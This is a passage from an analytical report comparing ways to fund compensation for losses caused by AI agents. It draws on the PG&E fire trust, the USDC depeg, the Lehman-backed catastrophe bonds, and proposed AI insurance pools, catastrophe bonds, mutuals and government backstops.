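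The shares had to sell for about $14.15 each to be worth $6.75 billion. They were trading at about $9, according to In These Times' *After Getting Burned By Wall Street, California Fire Victims Fight*, so they were worth only $4.3 billion when the trust received them. A year later they were still around $10. They had fallen 17% since January while the American stock market had risen 14%, according to United Policyholders' *After years of deadly fires PG&E again vows to do better*. Another large fire could have lowered the share price again while victims of the earlier fires waited for their money.

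The trust waited until January 2022 to sell any shares and sold the last in December 2023. The Fire Victim Trust (2024) lists nine sales, grouped here by period.

| Period | Shares sold | Proceeds | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and April 2022 | 100m | About $1.2bn | $12 |
| October 2022 to January 2023 | 190m | $2.82bn | About $15 |
| April and July 2023 | 120m | $1.8bn–$2.2bn (estimate) | $15–$18 (assumed) |
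| December 2023 | 68m | About $1.2bn | About $18 |

The first row uses proceeds from Insurance Journal's *Trust Distributed $1.69B to PG&E California Fire Victims in 2021* (2022). The second row assumes that the $2.82 billion in the Fire Victim Trust's *Trustee Announcement of Pro Rata Increase* (2023) covers all four sales in that period. The third row assumes prices between those of the sales before and after. By these figures, the shares raised $7.0 billion to $7.4 billion, more than the agreed $6.75 billion. Even if the 120 million shares had sold for only $12.75 each, the total would have reached the agreed amount.

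But the delay was expensive. The trust held the average share for two and a half years before selling it. If it had instead received $6.75 billion in cash in July 2020 and earned 5% a year, it would have had about $7.6 billion by then. Many victims also needed the money to rebuild their homes. By 30 June 2021 the trust had paid $436.4 million, 3.2% of the promised total, although slow claims processing was probably part of the reason.

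The trust had to pay every victim the same percentage of their award, so it couldn't set that percentage based on what it hoped to get for its shares. The percentage started at 30% in March 2021. In November 2022 the Fire Victim Trust (2022) told victims that its cash could safely cover 45% and that higher payments depended on selling more shares. The percentage reached 66% in April 2024. Paying this way was slower than Terra's first-come, first-served redemptions, but it protected people who filed late.

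Victims received less than their full awards mainly because the awards were larger than the fund. By the end of February 2024 the trust had paid $11.21 billion, mostly at 60% of each award, which implies total awards of nearly $19 billion. Even $13.5 billion in cash on the first day would have covered about 72% of them.

PG&E's shares are therefore good evidence against a rule that reserves of the issuer's own tokens or shares always fail. The shares recovered because the business survived. Millions of Californians still had to buy electricity from PG&E, and bankruptcy had settled the old claims. The trust also received the shares after the fires had pushed down their price. If PG&E had pledged the same number of shares before the fires, at the higher price, they would have appeared to cover far more than they actually did.

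An AI agent operator could offer its victims shares in the same way, but its customers can usually switch to a competitor within weeks, so the business might not survive long enough for the shares to recover.

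## Reserves held in outside assets: USDC, Dai and the Lehman catastrophe bonds

PG&E's victims had to wait for the company that had harmed them to recover. A reserve of assets issued by others, such as bank deposits or government debt, avoids that problem. But an issuer or custodian of those assets may also fail or close when a claim falls due. In March 2023, the failure of one bank pushed USDC, a stablecoin backed almost entirely by safe assets, down to 86 cents.

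### USDC and Silicon Valley Bank

Circle issues USDC and backs it with dollars and Treasury bills. In March 2023 these reserves totaled a little over $40 billion, with 77% in Treasury bills and the rest in cash at several banks, according to Blockworks' *Don't Panic*. About 8% of the reserves, or $3.3 billion, was at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which regulators closed on the morning of Friday 10 March after a run by depositors. Circle had ordered its money withdrawn on Thursday, according to *Coinbase offered $3B backstop to Circle in bid to stabilize USDC* (Roberts, 2023), but the $3.3 billion was still there when the bank failed.

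*In the Shadow of Bank Runs* (Du, Sonawane and Watsky, 2025) reconstructs the weekend hour by hour. Redemptions jumped as soon as SVB closed and peaked shortly before 10 p.m., when Circle announced how much it had there. Circle then said it could redeem coins only during banking hours, so redemptions nearly stopped until Monday. Anyone who wanted dollars sooner had to sell USDC to another trader, and the price fell to its low of 86 cents. On Sunday evening the US government promised to protect all of SVB's depositors. The price recovered sharply and returned to a dollar when Circle resumed redemptions on Monday.

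If SVB's depositors had received nothing, Circle would have lost about 8 cents per coin, leaving about 92 cents in reserves for each USDC. If they had recovered 80%, the loss would have been $660 million, or 1.6 cents per coin. Circle promised to cover any shortfall, but its equity at the end of 2023 was $340 million, about a tenth of the deposit. Coinbase, a large crypto exchange, reportedly offered a $3 billion backstop.

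The price fell below 92 cents partly because sellers accepted a discount to get dollars over a weekend. They may also have feared that others would redeem first. If Circle had redeemed half of all USDC at full value and then lost the whole deposit, only 84 cents would have backed each remaining coin. A price of 86 cents was therefore not obviously irrational, although by Monday the reserve had lost nothing.

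The quick recovery is weak evidence of what would have happened without the government's promise. Even with that promise, Circle's cash at US banks fell from $11.5 billion on 6 March to $3.7 billion on 31 March. Du and colleagues think that continued redemptions could have forced Circle to sell Treasury securities in a distressed market.

An underwriter holding 10 million USDC could have sold it for about $8.6 million at the low, or $10 million two days later. To pay a $100 million claim at the low, it would have needed about 116 million USDC. A contract that allowed three business days for payment would have avoided the shortfall, as would a claim payable in USDC. If an agent had sent a customer's 50,000 USDC to a stranger, the operator could have replaced it with 50,000 USDC, whatever the coin's price. Aave's Umbrella matches its reserves to its losses in the same way. USDC reserves don't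 match a customer's loss in dollars, such as the cost of rebuilding a database.

### How Dai fell with USDC

Dai was exposed to SVB through USDC. MakerDAO created Dai mainly by lending it against other crypto, typically worth 150% of the loan. To keep Dai at a dollar, MakerDAO also let people swap Dai and USDC one for one, and the USDC it took in became part of Dai's backing.

When USDC traded at 90 cents, a trader could buy 100 USDC for $90, exchange them for 100 new Dai and profit by selling the Dai for more than $90. These sales pushed Dai down towards the price of USDC. On each of 10 and 11 March, traders put in about 1 billion USDC, which used up the program's daily limit. Du and colleagues found that the two prices fell together while the program was open and separated on 11 March once it reached the limit.

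MakerDAO's members took just over two hours to approve a lower limit and a 1% fee, but their rules delayed the change by 48 hours, until most of the trouble was over. Meanwhile, MakerDAO had accepted about 2 billion USDC at full price. If USDC had stayed at 90 cents, MakerDAO would have lost about $200 million. Dai remained solvent, partly because of the extra collateral behind its loans, but Du and colleagues thought a longer crisis might have put its solvency in doubt.

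The fall spread to two smaller stablecoins that had no direct exposure to SVB. MakerDAO ran similar programs for USDP, issued by Paxos, and GUSD, issued by Gemini, so traders bought cheap Dai and exchanged it for those coins. They withdrew over 400 million USDP, more than half the total supply, and sold much of it. USDP fell to about 91 cents and GUSD to about 96 cents.

Suppose an underwriter had divided $9 million equally among USDC, USDP and GUSD, which had separate issuers and reserves. At their lows, the coins would have been worth $8.19 million, compared with $7.74 million if the underwriter had held only USDC. All three coins fell because of the same bank. The underwriter could not have found the connection between them in the issuers' reserve reports, because it came from MakerDAO's exchange programs. Tether's USDT, which had no such link, rose slightly above a dollar.

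### The catastrophe bonds that Lehman guaranteed

A catastrophe bond keeps the reserve separate from the insurer's own assets. The insurer pays a premium to a company created for the purpose, which sells bonds to investors and puts their money in a trust. If a specified disaster happens, the trust pays the insurer and the investors lose some or all of their money. Otherwise they get it back when the bond matures.

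*Catastrophe Bonds* (2018), a primer from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, uses the example of Mariah Re, which raised $100 million in 2010 to cover an American insurer against losses from tornadoes and thunderstorms. Its investors earned 6.25% a year plus the return on a Treasury money market fund, where the trust kept their money. Tornadoes in 2011 used up the full $100 million, and the insurer received it about three months after the loss, according to Artemis, which tracks these bonds. The trust already held the money when the storms hit, and storms do not reduce the value of Treasury bills.

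Before 2008, many trusts bought riskier assets and relied on a total return swap with an investment bank for protection. The bank took whatever the assets earned and paid the trust a market interest rate. The Royal Gazette reported that the bank also had to make up any shortfall in the collateral. A Lehman Brothers subsidiary provided this swap for four bonds, including Ajax Re, which covered the insurer Aspen against California earthquakes. According to Aspen's accounts, Lehman also directed Ajax Re's investments, within permitted limits.

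The swap had general wrong-way risk. When mortgage-related assets fell in value, Lehman owed the trusts more while also losing money on its own mortgages. Ajax Re ended its swap the day after Lehman filed for bankruptcy in September 2008.

Ajax Re had invested in bonds from another insurance vehicle, Ballantyne Re, which had bought mortgage securities, some of them subprime. British subsidiaries of Ambac and Assured Guaranty had guaranteed the Ballantyne bonds, according to *Cat Bonds Survive Earthquakes, Decline After Lehman's Collapse* (Unmack and Suess, 2008). Aspen's earthquake cover therefore depended first on a mortgage portfolio, then on the bond insurers' guarantee, and then on Lehman's guarantee. The fall in American house prices damaged all three, although Assured continued to pay claims.

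The four bonds fared very differently. The figures come from Artemis.

| Bond | Insurer it covered | Size | Loss | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajax Re | Aspen | $100m | $72m | 72% |
| Carillon | Munich Re | $51m | $31m | 61% |
| Willow Re | Allstate | $250m | $10m | 4% |
| Newton Re | Catlin | $150m | $4m | 3% |

Artemis' *Lehman Brothers related catastrophe bonds on credit watch* gives Carillon's size as $84.5 million, which would make its loss 37%. With either figure, the four bonds lost about a fifth of their combined value. They made up only around 4% of the $13.5 billion market, according to Insurance Insider ILS.

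The investors bore these losses because none of the insured disasters occurred. If a large earthquake had hit California in late 2008, Aspen would have been short of money instead. That December, a fund manager told Unmack and Suess that Ajax Re's collateral might be worth as little as 18 cents on the dollar, so $100 million of cover might have paid $18 million. Under the rule V ≥ L / (1 − d), the trust would have needed about $556 million of such assets to pay the full $100 million.

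Some of the fall was temporary. The same fund manager put Willow Re's collateral at 80 to 90 cents on the dollar, but the eventual loss was only 4%. Ajax Re's loss of 72% implies that its investors recovered 28 cents, up from 18. An insurer with earthquake claims to pay could not have waited for either recovery.

*A Comprehensive Overview of the Insurance-Linked Securities Market*, from the US insurance regulators' association NAIC, identifies Lehman's failure as only one cause of the catastrophe bonds' losses. The swaps did not require Lehman to add collateral as the trusts' assets fell in value. The trusts' investments were also too concentrated, and some matured later than the bonds they backed. If Lehman had been adding cash since 2007, the trusts would have had more money when it failed, but Lehman might have run out of cash sooner, as AIG did.

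No one issued a new catastrophe bond between September 2008 and January 2009. Afterwards, most trusts put investors' money in Treasury money market funds. Others used short-term loans secured by high-quality collateral, which a third party held and valued every day. These arrangements seem to have solved the problem. Artemis lists only two later losses that it attributes to a collateral shortfall, both in 2014. They were $20,242 on a $100 million bond and $28,375 on a $150 million bond, or about 0.02% each.

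The safer investments earned less. The NAIC noted that Treasury funds paid virtually nothing at the time, so investors depended almost entirely on the insurer's premium for their return. A bond covering AI losses could use the same funds.

### USDe and a wrong price on Binance

Sound collateral can also be lost if the program that values it uses a wrong price. USDe is a stablecoin backed by crypto and by derivatives meant to offset changes in the crypto's price. In October 2025 it dropped to $0.65 on the exchange Binance while staying within 0.3% of its usual price in the wider market. *Stablecoins as the Monetary Substrate for AI Agents*, a May 2026 IEEE brief by Airre and Lijour, attributes the drop to a fault in Binance's oracle, the feed that supplies asset prices to programs.

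Suppose an operator has pledged 1 million USDe for a debt of $600,000, and the lender may sell the collateral if its value falls below $720,000. At a price of $0.65, the collateral appears to be worth $650,000, so the lender's program sells about 923,000 USDe to recover the $600,000. Those coins would have sold for about $920,000 on other exchanges, so the operator loses some $320,000 even though the price of USDe has barely changed there. If the operator was holding the coins to pay customers' claims, it has lost most of that reserve.

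The lenders to Stream Finance had the opposite problem, because their software used a fixed price that didn't change during a real collapse. Taking the median price from several exchanges would help with a fault like Binance's. With prices of $0.65, $0.998 and $0.999, the median is $0.998, while the average is only $0.88. A lender could also wait an hour before selling. But waiting would have been costly with TerraUSD, whose price really was collapsing, so the right delay depends on how likely the lender thinks a real failure is.

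### What the GENIUS Act requires

The United States has set rules for what issuers such as Circle may hold. The GENIUS Act became law in July 2025, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its main rule under the Act on 21 October 2026. Both take effect on 18 January 2027, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). The rule applies to national banks, other federally approved companies, and some foreign and state-approved issuers. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed rules for the issuers it supervises in April 2026, according to Chapman's *GENIUS Act Rulemaking and Reporting Tracker* (2026).

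Issuers may back their coins with cash, balances at the Federal Reserve, deposits that an insured bank must repay on demand, and short-term Treasury securities, among other assets. Dechert's *GENIUS Act* describes the OCC's February 2026 proposal, which required issuers to keep their reserves separate from their other assets, either themselves or with an eligible financial institution. The reserves always had to be worth at least as much as all the coins outstanding. The law also requires a monthly report on the reserves, which an accounting firm examines and the chief executive and chief financial officer certify.

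These rules would have disqualified the assets used as backing in some of the earlier failures. An issuer can't count its own token as reserves, as Terraform Labs did with LUNA, or mortgage bonds like those behind Ajax Re. Keeping reserves separate should also make it harder for an issuer to spend them or for its other creditors to claim them.

But Circle's deposit at SVB would have been an eligible asset. SVB was an insured bank, although the insurance covered only $250,000 per depositor. The risk of a similar loss depends largely on limits on how much of its reserves an issuer can keep at any one bank. According to Pillsbury, the OCC asked in its proposal whether its numerical concentration limits should be mandatory or just one way to meet a more general standard. If Circle had kept no more than 2% of its reserves at any one bank, SVB's failure could have cost it at most 2 cents per coin.

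The OCC also proposed capital requirements that vary with an issuer's business and risks. These requirements matter because a reserve worth exactly as much as the coins has no margin for loss. If an issuer with $40 billion of coins loses 1% of its reserves, it needs $400 million from somewhere else, which is more than Circle's equity at the end of 2023.

The final rule sets standards for redemption, but a coin that can be redeemed for a dollar can still trade for less on exchanges. Du and colleagues note that issuers tend to let only a few institutions redeem coins directly, so everyone else has to sell to another trader. An operator that holds USDC as a reserve would therefore benefit from an account with Circle, which might let it redeem coins instead of selling them at a discount, at least on weekdays.

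According to Dechert, the OCC's proposed custody rules also covered stablecoins that customers pledge as collateral, and made custodians responsible for overseeing any other firm they use to hold those stablecoins. An underwriter that left an operator's USDC with a regulated custodian would benefit from that oversight. But the Act doesn't specify how much USDC the operator must set aside or how long it must stay there.

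### Choosing a stablecoin for an agent

Agents already make many small payments in stablecoins. Airre and Lijour report that x402, a system that lets programs pay for web services, had handled more than 35 million transactions by January 2026, worth about $10 million in total, or less than 30 cents each on average. A 14% fall in the coin is negligible for a payment that small but serious for the reserve behind an agent that handles millions of dollars.

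Airre and Lijour compare stablecoins by how often they lose their peg and how well they comply with US rules. They define a depeg as a fall or rise of more than 2% that lasts more than an hour. Their compliance score runs from 0 to 1 and averages five measures, including licences and audits.

| Coin | Depegs (% a year) | Compliance score | Suitability for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| USDC | 0.25 | 0.90 | High |
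| PYUSD (PayPal) | Under 0.1 | 0.80 | High |
| USDT | 0.20 | 0.44 | Medium to high |
| Dai | 0.50 | 0.36 | Medium |
| USDe | 1.0 | 0.28 | Low |

The depeg rates look much too low. A rate of 0.25% a year means one event in 400 years, but USDC launched in 2018 and lost its peg in 2023. One event in about eight years is closer to 12% a year. The rate for USDe has a different problem, since its only listed event is the fault on Binance. That fault endangered anyone who had pledged USDe there, but it is weak evidence of how well the coin holds its value.

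The method for choosing a coin first removes coins with low compliance scores or too high a risk of losing value. For small payments, it also removes coins with high transaction costs, and for large settlements, it keeps only coins with a compliance score above 0.9. It then picks the remaining coin with the greatest benefit after subtracting risk. As written, the method rejects every coin in the table for large settlements, because USDC scores exactly 0.90. The threshold was probably meant to include 0.90.

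Airre and Lijour also add a penalty when several of an agent's tasks rely on the same coin:

penalty = γ × √(sum of Cov(Lᵢ, Lⱼ) over all pairs of tasks that use the same coin).

Lᵢ and Lⱼ are the losses on two tasks. Their covariance, Cov, is large when both tend to lose money at the same time, and γ measures how much the owner dislikes risk. Suppose an agent has ten tasks that each hold $10,000 in the same coin, which has a 10% chance of falling 14% in a year. The expected total loss is $1,400, and with γ set to 1 the penalty is about $2,800. Moving five tasks to a second coin with the same risk reduces the penalty to about $1,900.

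That reduction makes sense if the two coins fail independently. If USDC and Dai fall together, as they did in March 2023, the risk is unchanged and the penalty should still be $2,800. The formula doesn't account for this because it counts only pairs of tasks that share a coin. Airre and Lijour also limit their assumption about contagion to algorithmic and synthetic coins such as TerraUSD and USDe, although the USDC crisis began with dollars held in a bank.

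An underwriter could correct the formula by grouping coins that share a bank, a custodian or an exchange program, and treating each group as one coin. It would have to check the groups regularly, since a project like MakerDAO can create a new link at any time. More simply, it could hold only enough stablecoins to pay claims due within hours and keep the rest in Treasury bills. With $1 million of a $10 million reserve in USDC, a repeat of March 2023 would cost at most about $140,000, even if the underwriter sold every coin at the lowest price.

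## Insurance pools and catastrophe bonds proposed for AI losses

A company that buys insurance is backed by outside assets without having to build its own reserve, because insurers keep most of their money in bonds and other investments that don't depend on any one customer. But as of late 2026, insurers sell only limited cover for AI losses. Developers and researchers have considered four other arrangements: insurers owned by developers, catastrophe bonds, an industry-wide mutual fund, and a government guarantee. Some of these would still have their money after a failure shared by many agents, but others might lose much of it.

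### What insurers cover in late 2026

Most cover for agent losses still comes from older policies that don't mention AI, and insurers are securing the right to remove that cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 insurance groups filed for AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company might lose its cover just because a claimant's lawyer mentions AI in the complaint. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions they get approved, however, and AIG says it has no current plans to use its own.

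Cyber insurers have mostly clarified how their existing policy wording applies to agents, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But some are discussing whether to exclude losses that a single model causes at many organisations. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude such losses for now, which would remove cover for the event most likely to exhaust other reserves.

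A few companies sell policies written for AI. Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million per customer, with capital from Chaucer and Axis Capital, which operate in the Lloyd's of London market. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover that pays when a model performs worse than an agreed standard. In November 2026, Cowbell announced a policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). Rosanes (2026) explains in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* that the policy covers some losses that fall outside standard cyber and general liability policies.

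These limits apply to each customer, so 20 full claims of $50 million would total $1 billion. Some of the newest companies have very little money. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor its customers' agents, block dangerous actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. It had just raised $10 million, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Even if Harbor spent none of that on staff or software, ten claims of $1 million would use it up. When a start-up sells policies for a larger insurer, customers depend on the larger insurer's capital.

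The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whom CSIS cites, argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop, as one did for cyber risk. Their view is plausible for failures that happen one at a time, but the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and a failure shared by many agents could come much sooner.

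### Developers that insure themselves

AI developers have little insurance compared with what they might owe. OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Dey (2025), although one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a copyright case brought by authors, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

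That filing, the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, became public in October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports its warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without an upper limit, so no reserve is certain to be large enough for them.

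The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were exploring using investors' money to settle lawsuits. OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and funds to cover its own risks. CSIS says both developers discussed a captive, but Dey's summary mentions such talks only at OpenAI and says Anthropic was partly using its own funds. Neither company immediately responded to questions about the report.

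Cash that investors pay in before a failure can be held safely in Treasury bills, but a developer that waits until afterwards may be unable to raise any. A captive insurer, which the developer owns, could reduce this risk by collecting the developer's cash early and keeping it separate from the rest of the business. CSIS calls a captive "a balance sheet partition" because it moves the parent's money without adding any from outside.

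The partition fails if the captive invests in its parent. Suppose a developer puts $1 billion into a captive, which lends $800 million back to it and keeps $200 million in Treasury bills. A serious failure then bankrupts the developer, and its creditors recover 40 cents on the dollar. The captive has $200 million in bills and recovers $320 million from the loan, so it can pay only $520 million of a $1 billion claim. The loan is own-issued backing, like a pledge of the developer's shares. With the same mix of assets, the captive would have needed about $1.92 billion to pay the full claim.

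A captive that held only Treasury bills could have paid the whole $1 billion. A captive can also buy reinsurance, which brings in outside money, but reinsurers have the same reasons as other insurers to avoid covering a common failure.

### Catastrophe bonds for AI developers

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers raise money from outside investors by selling catastrophe bonds. A trust would hold the investors' money in safe assets that are easy to sell, and the developer would pay the investors a yearly coupon. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, the trust would release some or all of the money to pay for the damage.

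The proposal estimates the coupon from the expected annual loss, which it puts at 2% of the money invested. This would be right if, for example, investors had a 2% chance each year of losing everything. It then adds four to six times as much to attract investors to a risk they can't measure well:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support this much cover:

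$50m / 14% = $357m, or $50m / 10% = $500m.

The 2% expected loss is a guess, and the amount of cover depends heavily on it. If it were 4%, the same method would give a coupon of 20% to 28%, and $50 million would buy only $179 million to $250 million of cover.

The total also overstates what one developer could use. Under the proposal, each developer would pay a price tied to an independent index of its safety practices. If each also had its own bond, a developer that failed would have only about $70 million to $100 million in cover. If the five shared one pool, a single failure could use up the cover for all of them.

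At a 10% coupon, a developer with a $100 million bond pays $10 million a year, which adds up to its full cover every ten years. If it saved those payments in a captive instead, it would have only $30 million plus interest after three years, while the bond would provide $100 million from the first day. This is a good reason to pay such a high price if a large failure could happen soon.

The investors' money would keep its value in a common failure if the trust held Treasury bills rather than the riskier assets that the Lehman-backed bonds relied on in 2008. However, the investors would probably lose money elsewhere. Suppose a fund has $5 million in an AI catastrophe bond and $30 million in AI shares. A failure wipes out the bond and takes 30% off the shares, so the fund loses $14 million. With a hurricane bond of the same size, a disaster would cost the fund only $5 million. Investors therefore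 have reason to demand a higher coupon on AI bonds.

AI Frontiers acknowledges this correlation and suggests that investors could offset it by betting against technology shares. That can be expensive. To make $5 million when AI shares fall 30%, a fund must bet against about $16.7 million of them. If the shares rise 20% in a normal year, the fund loses $3.3 million on the bet and earns $0.7 million from a 14% coupon on a $5 million bond. A fund that already owns AI shares could reduce its risk more simply by selling some of them.

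The correlation would cause more trouble after a payout, when the trust would be empty and the developers would have to find new investors just as AI shares had fallen. If those investors wanted a 25% coupon, $50 million of premiums would buy only $200 million of cover, and the developers might no longer be able to afford the premiums. Victims of a second failure might therefore receive nothing, even though the reserve was sound enough to pay victims of the first.

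Trout and colleagues expect catastrophe bonds to play a small part. In cyber insurance, the bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover, partly because every dollar of cover has to sit in a trust. Trout and colleagues also point out that developers know far more about their models than investors do, so someone would still have to assess each model before selling a bond. AI Frontiers suggests that a failure to sell the bonds would be a sign AI is riskier than developers thought. It could equally mean that investors found the bonds too complicated or already owned too many AI shares.

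### A mutual and calls on its members

Trout and colleagues also propose a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The leading AI developers would pay premiums into it and in effect insure one another against catastrophes, with some help from conventional insurers. The proposal is modeled on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that plays a large part in the American nuclear industry's self-regulation.

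The best argument for a mutual is that it could prevent failures. A catastrophe at one developer would damage the others' reputations, and they would have to help pay for it, so each would have a reason to check the others' safety practices. They would understand the technology better than an outside insurer. They could also share the cost of safety research that no developer wants to fund alone because its competitors would benefit too. Trout and colleagues argue that mutuals have the best historical record of combining private oversight with lasting financial protection. But AI developers compete closely and might hide weaknesses from each other, so the mutual would need staff independent of any single member.

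A new mutual would start with little money. If five members each paid $50 million a year, it would have $750 million after three years without a claim. Held in Treasury bills, that money would keep its value in a failure that affected all the members, but it would cover only part of a $2 billion loss. The mutual would have to collect the rest from its members afterwards.

The American nuclear industry already relies on payments like these. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, money for accident victims comes in three layers.

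| Layer | Who pays | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Conventional insurers | $500m |
| Second | The nuclear industry collectively, after an accident | $13bn |
| Third | The government | Losses above the first two layers |

In a table, Trout and colleagues list a first layer of $500 million and a second in the low tens of billions for nuclear power. CSIS presents these amounts as their sketch for AI, but Trout and colleagues describe the proportions in their AI diagram as illustrative.

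The second layer consists of promised payments, so its value depends on how many companies can pay when the money is due. Split across about a hundred commercial reactors, $13 billion is roughly $130 million per reactor, and a default on one reactor's share would remove about 1% of the layer. If five AI developers shared a layer of the same size, each would owe $2.6 billion, and one default would remove a fifth of it.

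Nuclear operators would also be less likely to default together. Many belong to utilities that sell electricity at prices regulators set to cover their costs, and households would keep buying it after an accident at another company's plant. Operators could still default together, because some sell at market prices and regulators might shut down similar reactors.

AI developers have no such protected income. If an attack worked against every leading model, customers might switch off their agents until someone found a fix, and all the developers would lose revenue. Those that relied on investors to fund their losses would struggle to raise more money. If the developer at fault and two others couldn't pay, the remaining two would contribute $5.2 billion of the promised $13 billion, even if all five had intended to pay.

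Google and Meta could probably pay because they have large advertising businesses. But their strength gives them less reason to join, since they would be promising to pay for weaker competitors. A law could require them to join. Trout and colleagues discuss a liability rule that would make the rest of the industry responsible for damage that would otherwise bankrupt the company at fault. The rule would give victims more companies to claim against, but it wouldn't make those companies better able to pay during a slump.

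A mutual of businesses that run agents would have many more members, but they could still share a weakness. Suppose 500 operators each promise to pay up to $200,000 after a failure, for a total of $100 million. A flaw in one model then costs 135 of them $500,000 each, or $67.5 million. If those 135 can't pay their share, the other 365 can still cover the losses by contributing up to $73 million. But if a third of the 365 can't pay either, because customers have lost trust in agents and left them short of cash, the mutual collects only about $49 million.

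If the five developers prefunded part of the calls by each depositing $500 million in Treasury bills, victims would have $2.5 billion that didn't depend on the developers' later financial condition. Giving up five percentage points a year in returns on the deposit would cost each developer $25 million annually. That is cheaper than a catastrophe bond of the same size, but the developer's own money would be at risk.

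### A government backstop

A national government can pay even when developers, insurers and investors have all lost money, because it can tax the whole economy and borrow in its own currency. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that AI investment accounted for more than one percentage point of American economic growth in 2025, so a crash in AI investment would reduce tax revenue. Still, the United States could borrow $20 billion for victims far more easily than a developer could after a catastrophe.

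Whether the government would choose to pay is a political question unless a law settles it beforehand. Trout and colleagues argue that the government already acts as an unofficial insurer of last resort, because it can't credibly promise to refuse help after a disaster. This encourages moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. A developer that expects a rescue may spend less on safety or insurance, and it pays nothing for the expected help.

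A government backstop could make the problem better or worse. The government could charge premiums and require security measures in return. Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest profit, though this may be partly luck, because no American nuclear accident has yet been large enough to need the third layer. Trout and colleagues describe the federal programme for terrorism losses, created after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as a subsidy, and cite evidence that it has produced moral hazard. Their report has coauthors at several insurers and brokers, which could benefit from selling AI policies with a government backstop.

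The terrorism programme helped bring private insurers back. After the 2001 attacks, so many insurers stopped covering terrorism that airlines couldn't fly and builders couldn't meet the terms of their loans. Trout and colleagues estimate that the attacks cost about $150 billion in 2026 dollars. Loss of life and property made up $56 billion of that, and the withdrawal of insurance was one of several causes of the rest. A backstop for AI could therefore make private cover easier to renew after a common failure, which is where catastrophe bonds look weakest.

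CSIS also favours layered coverage like Price-Anderson's, in which private money pays first. It recommends that Congress prepare the backstop but wait for better data on losses before setting the amounts. If Abraham and Sharkey are right about insurability, it argues, the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. This argument overlooks moral hazard, because developers could take more risk as soon as the law passed.

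The law would also have to specify what happens if a private layer can't pay its full share. Under the Price-Anderson amounts, insurers would owe $0.5 billion of a $30 billion loss, the industry $13 billion and the government $16.5 billion. If the industry could pay only $5.2 billion, victims would be $7.8 billion short even after the government paid its full share. The government could cover the shortfall at once and recover it from developers over several years, but it would then be lending to companies in trouble, and those companies would have less reason to keep cash ready.

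### When the money is released

Each of these arrangements needs a trigger, the event that obliges someone to pay. AI Frontiers describes three basic types of trigger and a combination of two of them.

| Trigger | When victims can be paid | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Court decision | After a court awards damages | Accurate but slow |
| Measured event | After, for example, an AI gains access to resources above a set level | May miss real damage, or pay when there is little |
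| Industry losses | After AI losses across the industry pass a set total | Careful developers share the cost of careless ones |
| Measured event, then court | The event locks up the money, and a court later releases it | Secure but still slow |

Court cases about new kinds of loss can take years. The drug company Merck fought its insurers over roughly $1.4 billion of damage from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which the insurers argued fell under an exclusion for acts of war. They settled in January 2024, a day before a hearing at New Jersey's highest court. To avoid a similar dispute, CSIS recommends that a law define in advance which model failures count, how large the losses must be, and which official certifies them. This would be harder than for nuclear power, because reactor locations are known, while one flawed model may cause damage at thousands of businesses.

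How much victims lose from a delay depends mainly on the backing. Treasury bills in a trust would keep their dollar value during a five-year court case, although 3% annual inflation would cut the buying power of $100 million to $86 million. A captive's loan to its parent developer could lose most of its value as lawsuits accumulated and customers left. The developer might recover in that time, as PG&E did, but victims would bear the risk that it didn't, without having chosen to.

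Unpaid calls on a mutual's members are the most exposed to delay, because a trigger can lock up only money already paid into a trust. Members could be required to pay into escrow soon after a measured event, with the money returned if a court later rejects the claims. Speed would help, since a company's condition can keep worsening after the event. CrowdStrike's shares, for example, reached their low more than two weeks after its outage. But a quick call could also push a weak member into bankruptcy over claims that later fail.

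A catastrophe bond has a different timing problem because it matures on a fixed date. If a failure happens in the last month of a three-year bond and the contract requires a court decision before paying claims, investors could get their money back long before the verdict. The contract therefore has to let the trust keep the money while a case is open. Investors would want to be paid for that extra time. Requiring a measured event before the trust can keep the money past maturity would at least stop claimants from locking it up with weak lawsuits.

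If a catastrophe bond pays only after a court judgment, the developer's bankruptcy could block the payment. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing normally halts lawsuits against the company, so if a developer collapsed after a catastrophe, the judgment might never come, however safe the Treasury bills backing the bond were. If the trust paid the developer, other creditors might also claim a share. The contract could avoid both problems by having an independent assessor decide claims and the trust pay victims directly.

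## Comparing reserve designs on the same loss

Treasury bills held in a trust do not help victims if a contract or a court case prevents payment. Past reserves have failed this way as well as by losing value.

| Case | What backed the promise | Link between the backing and the loss | What failed first | Who was paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
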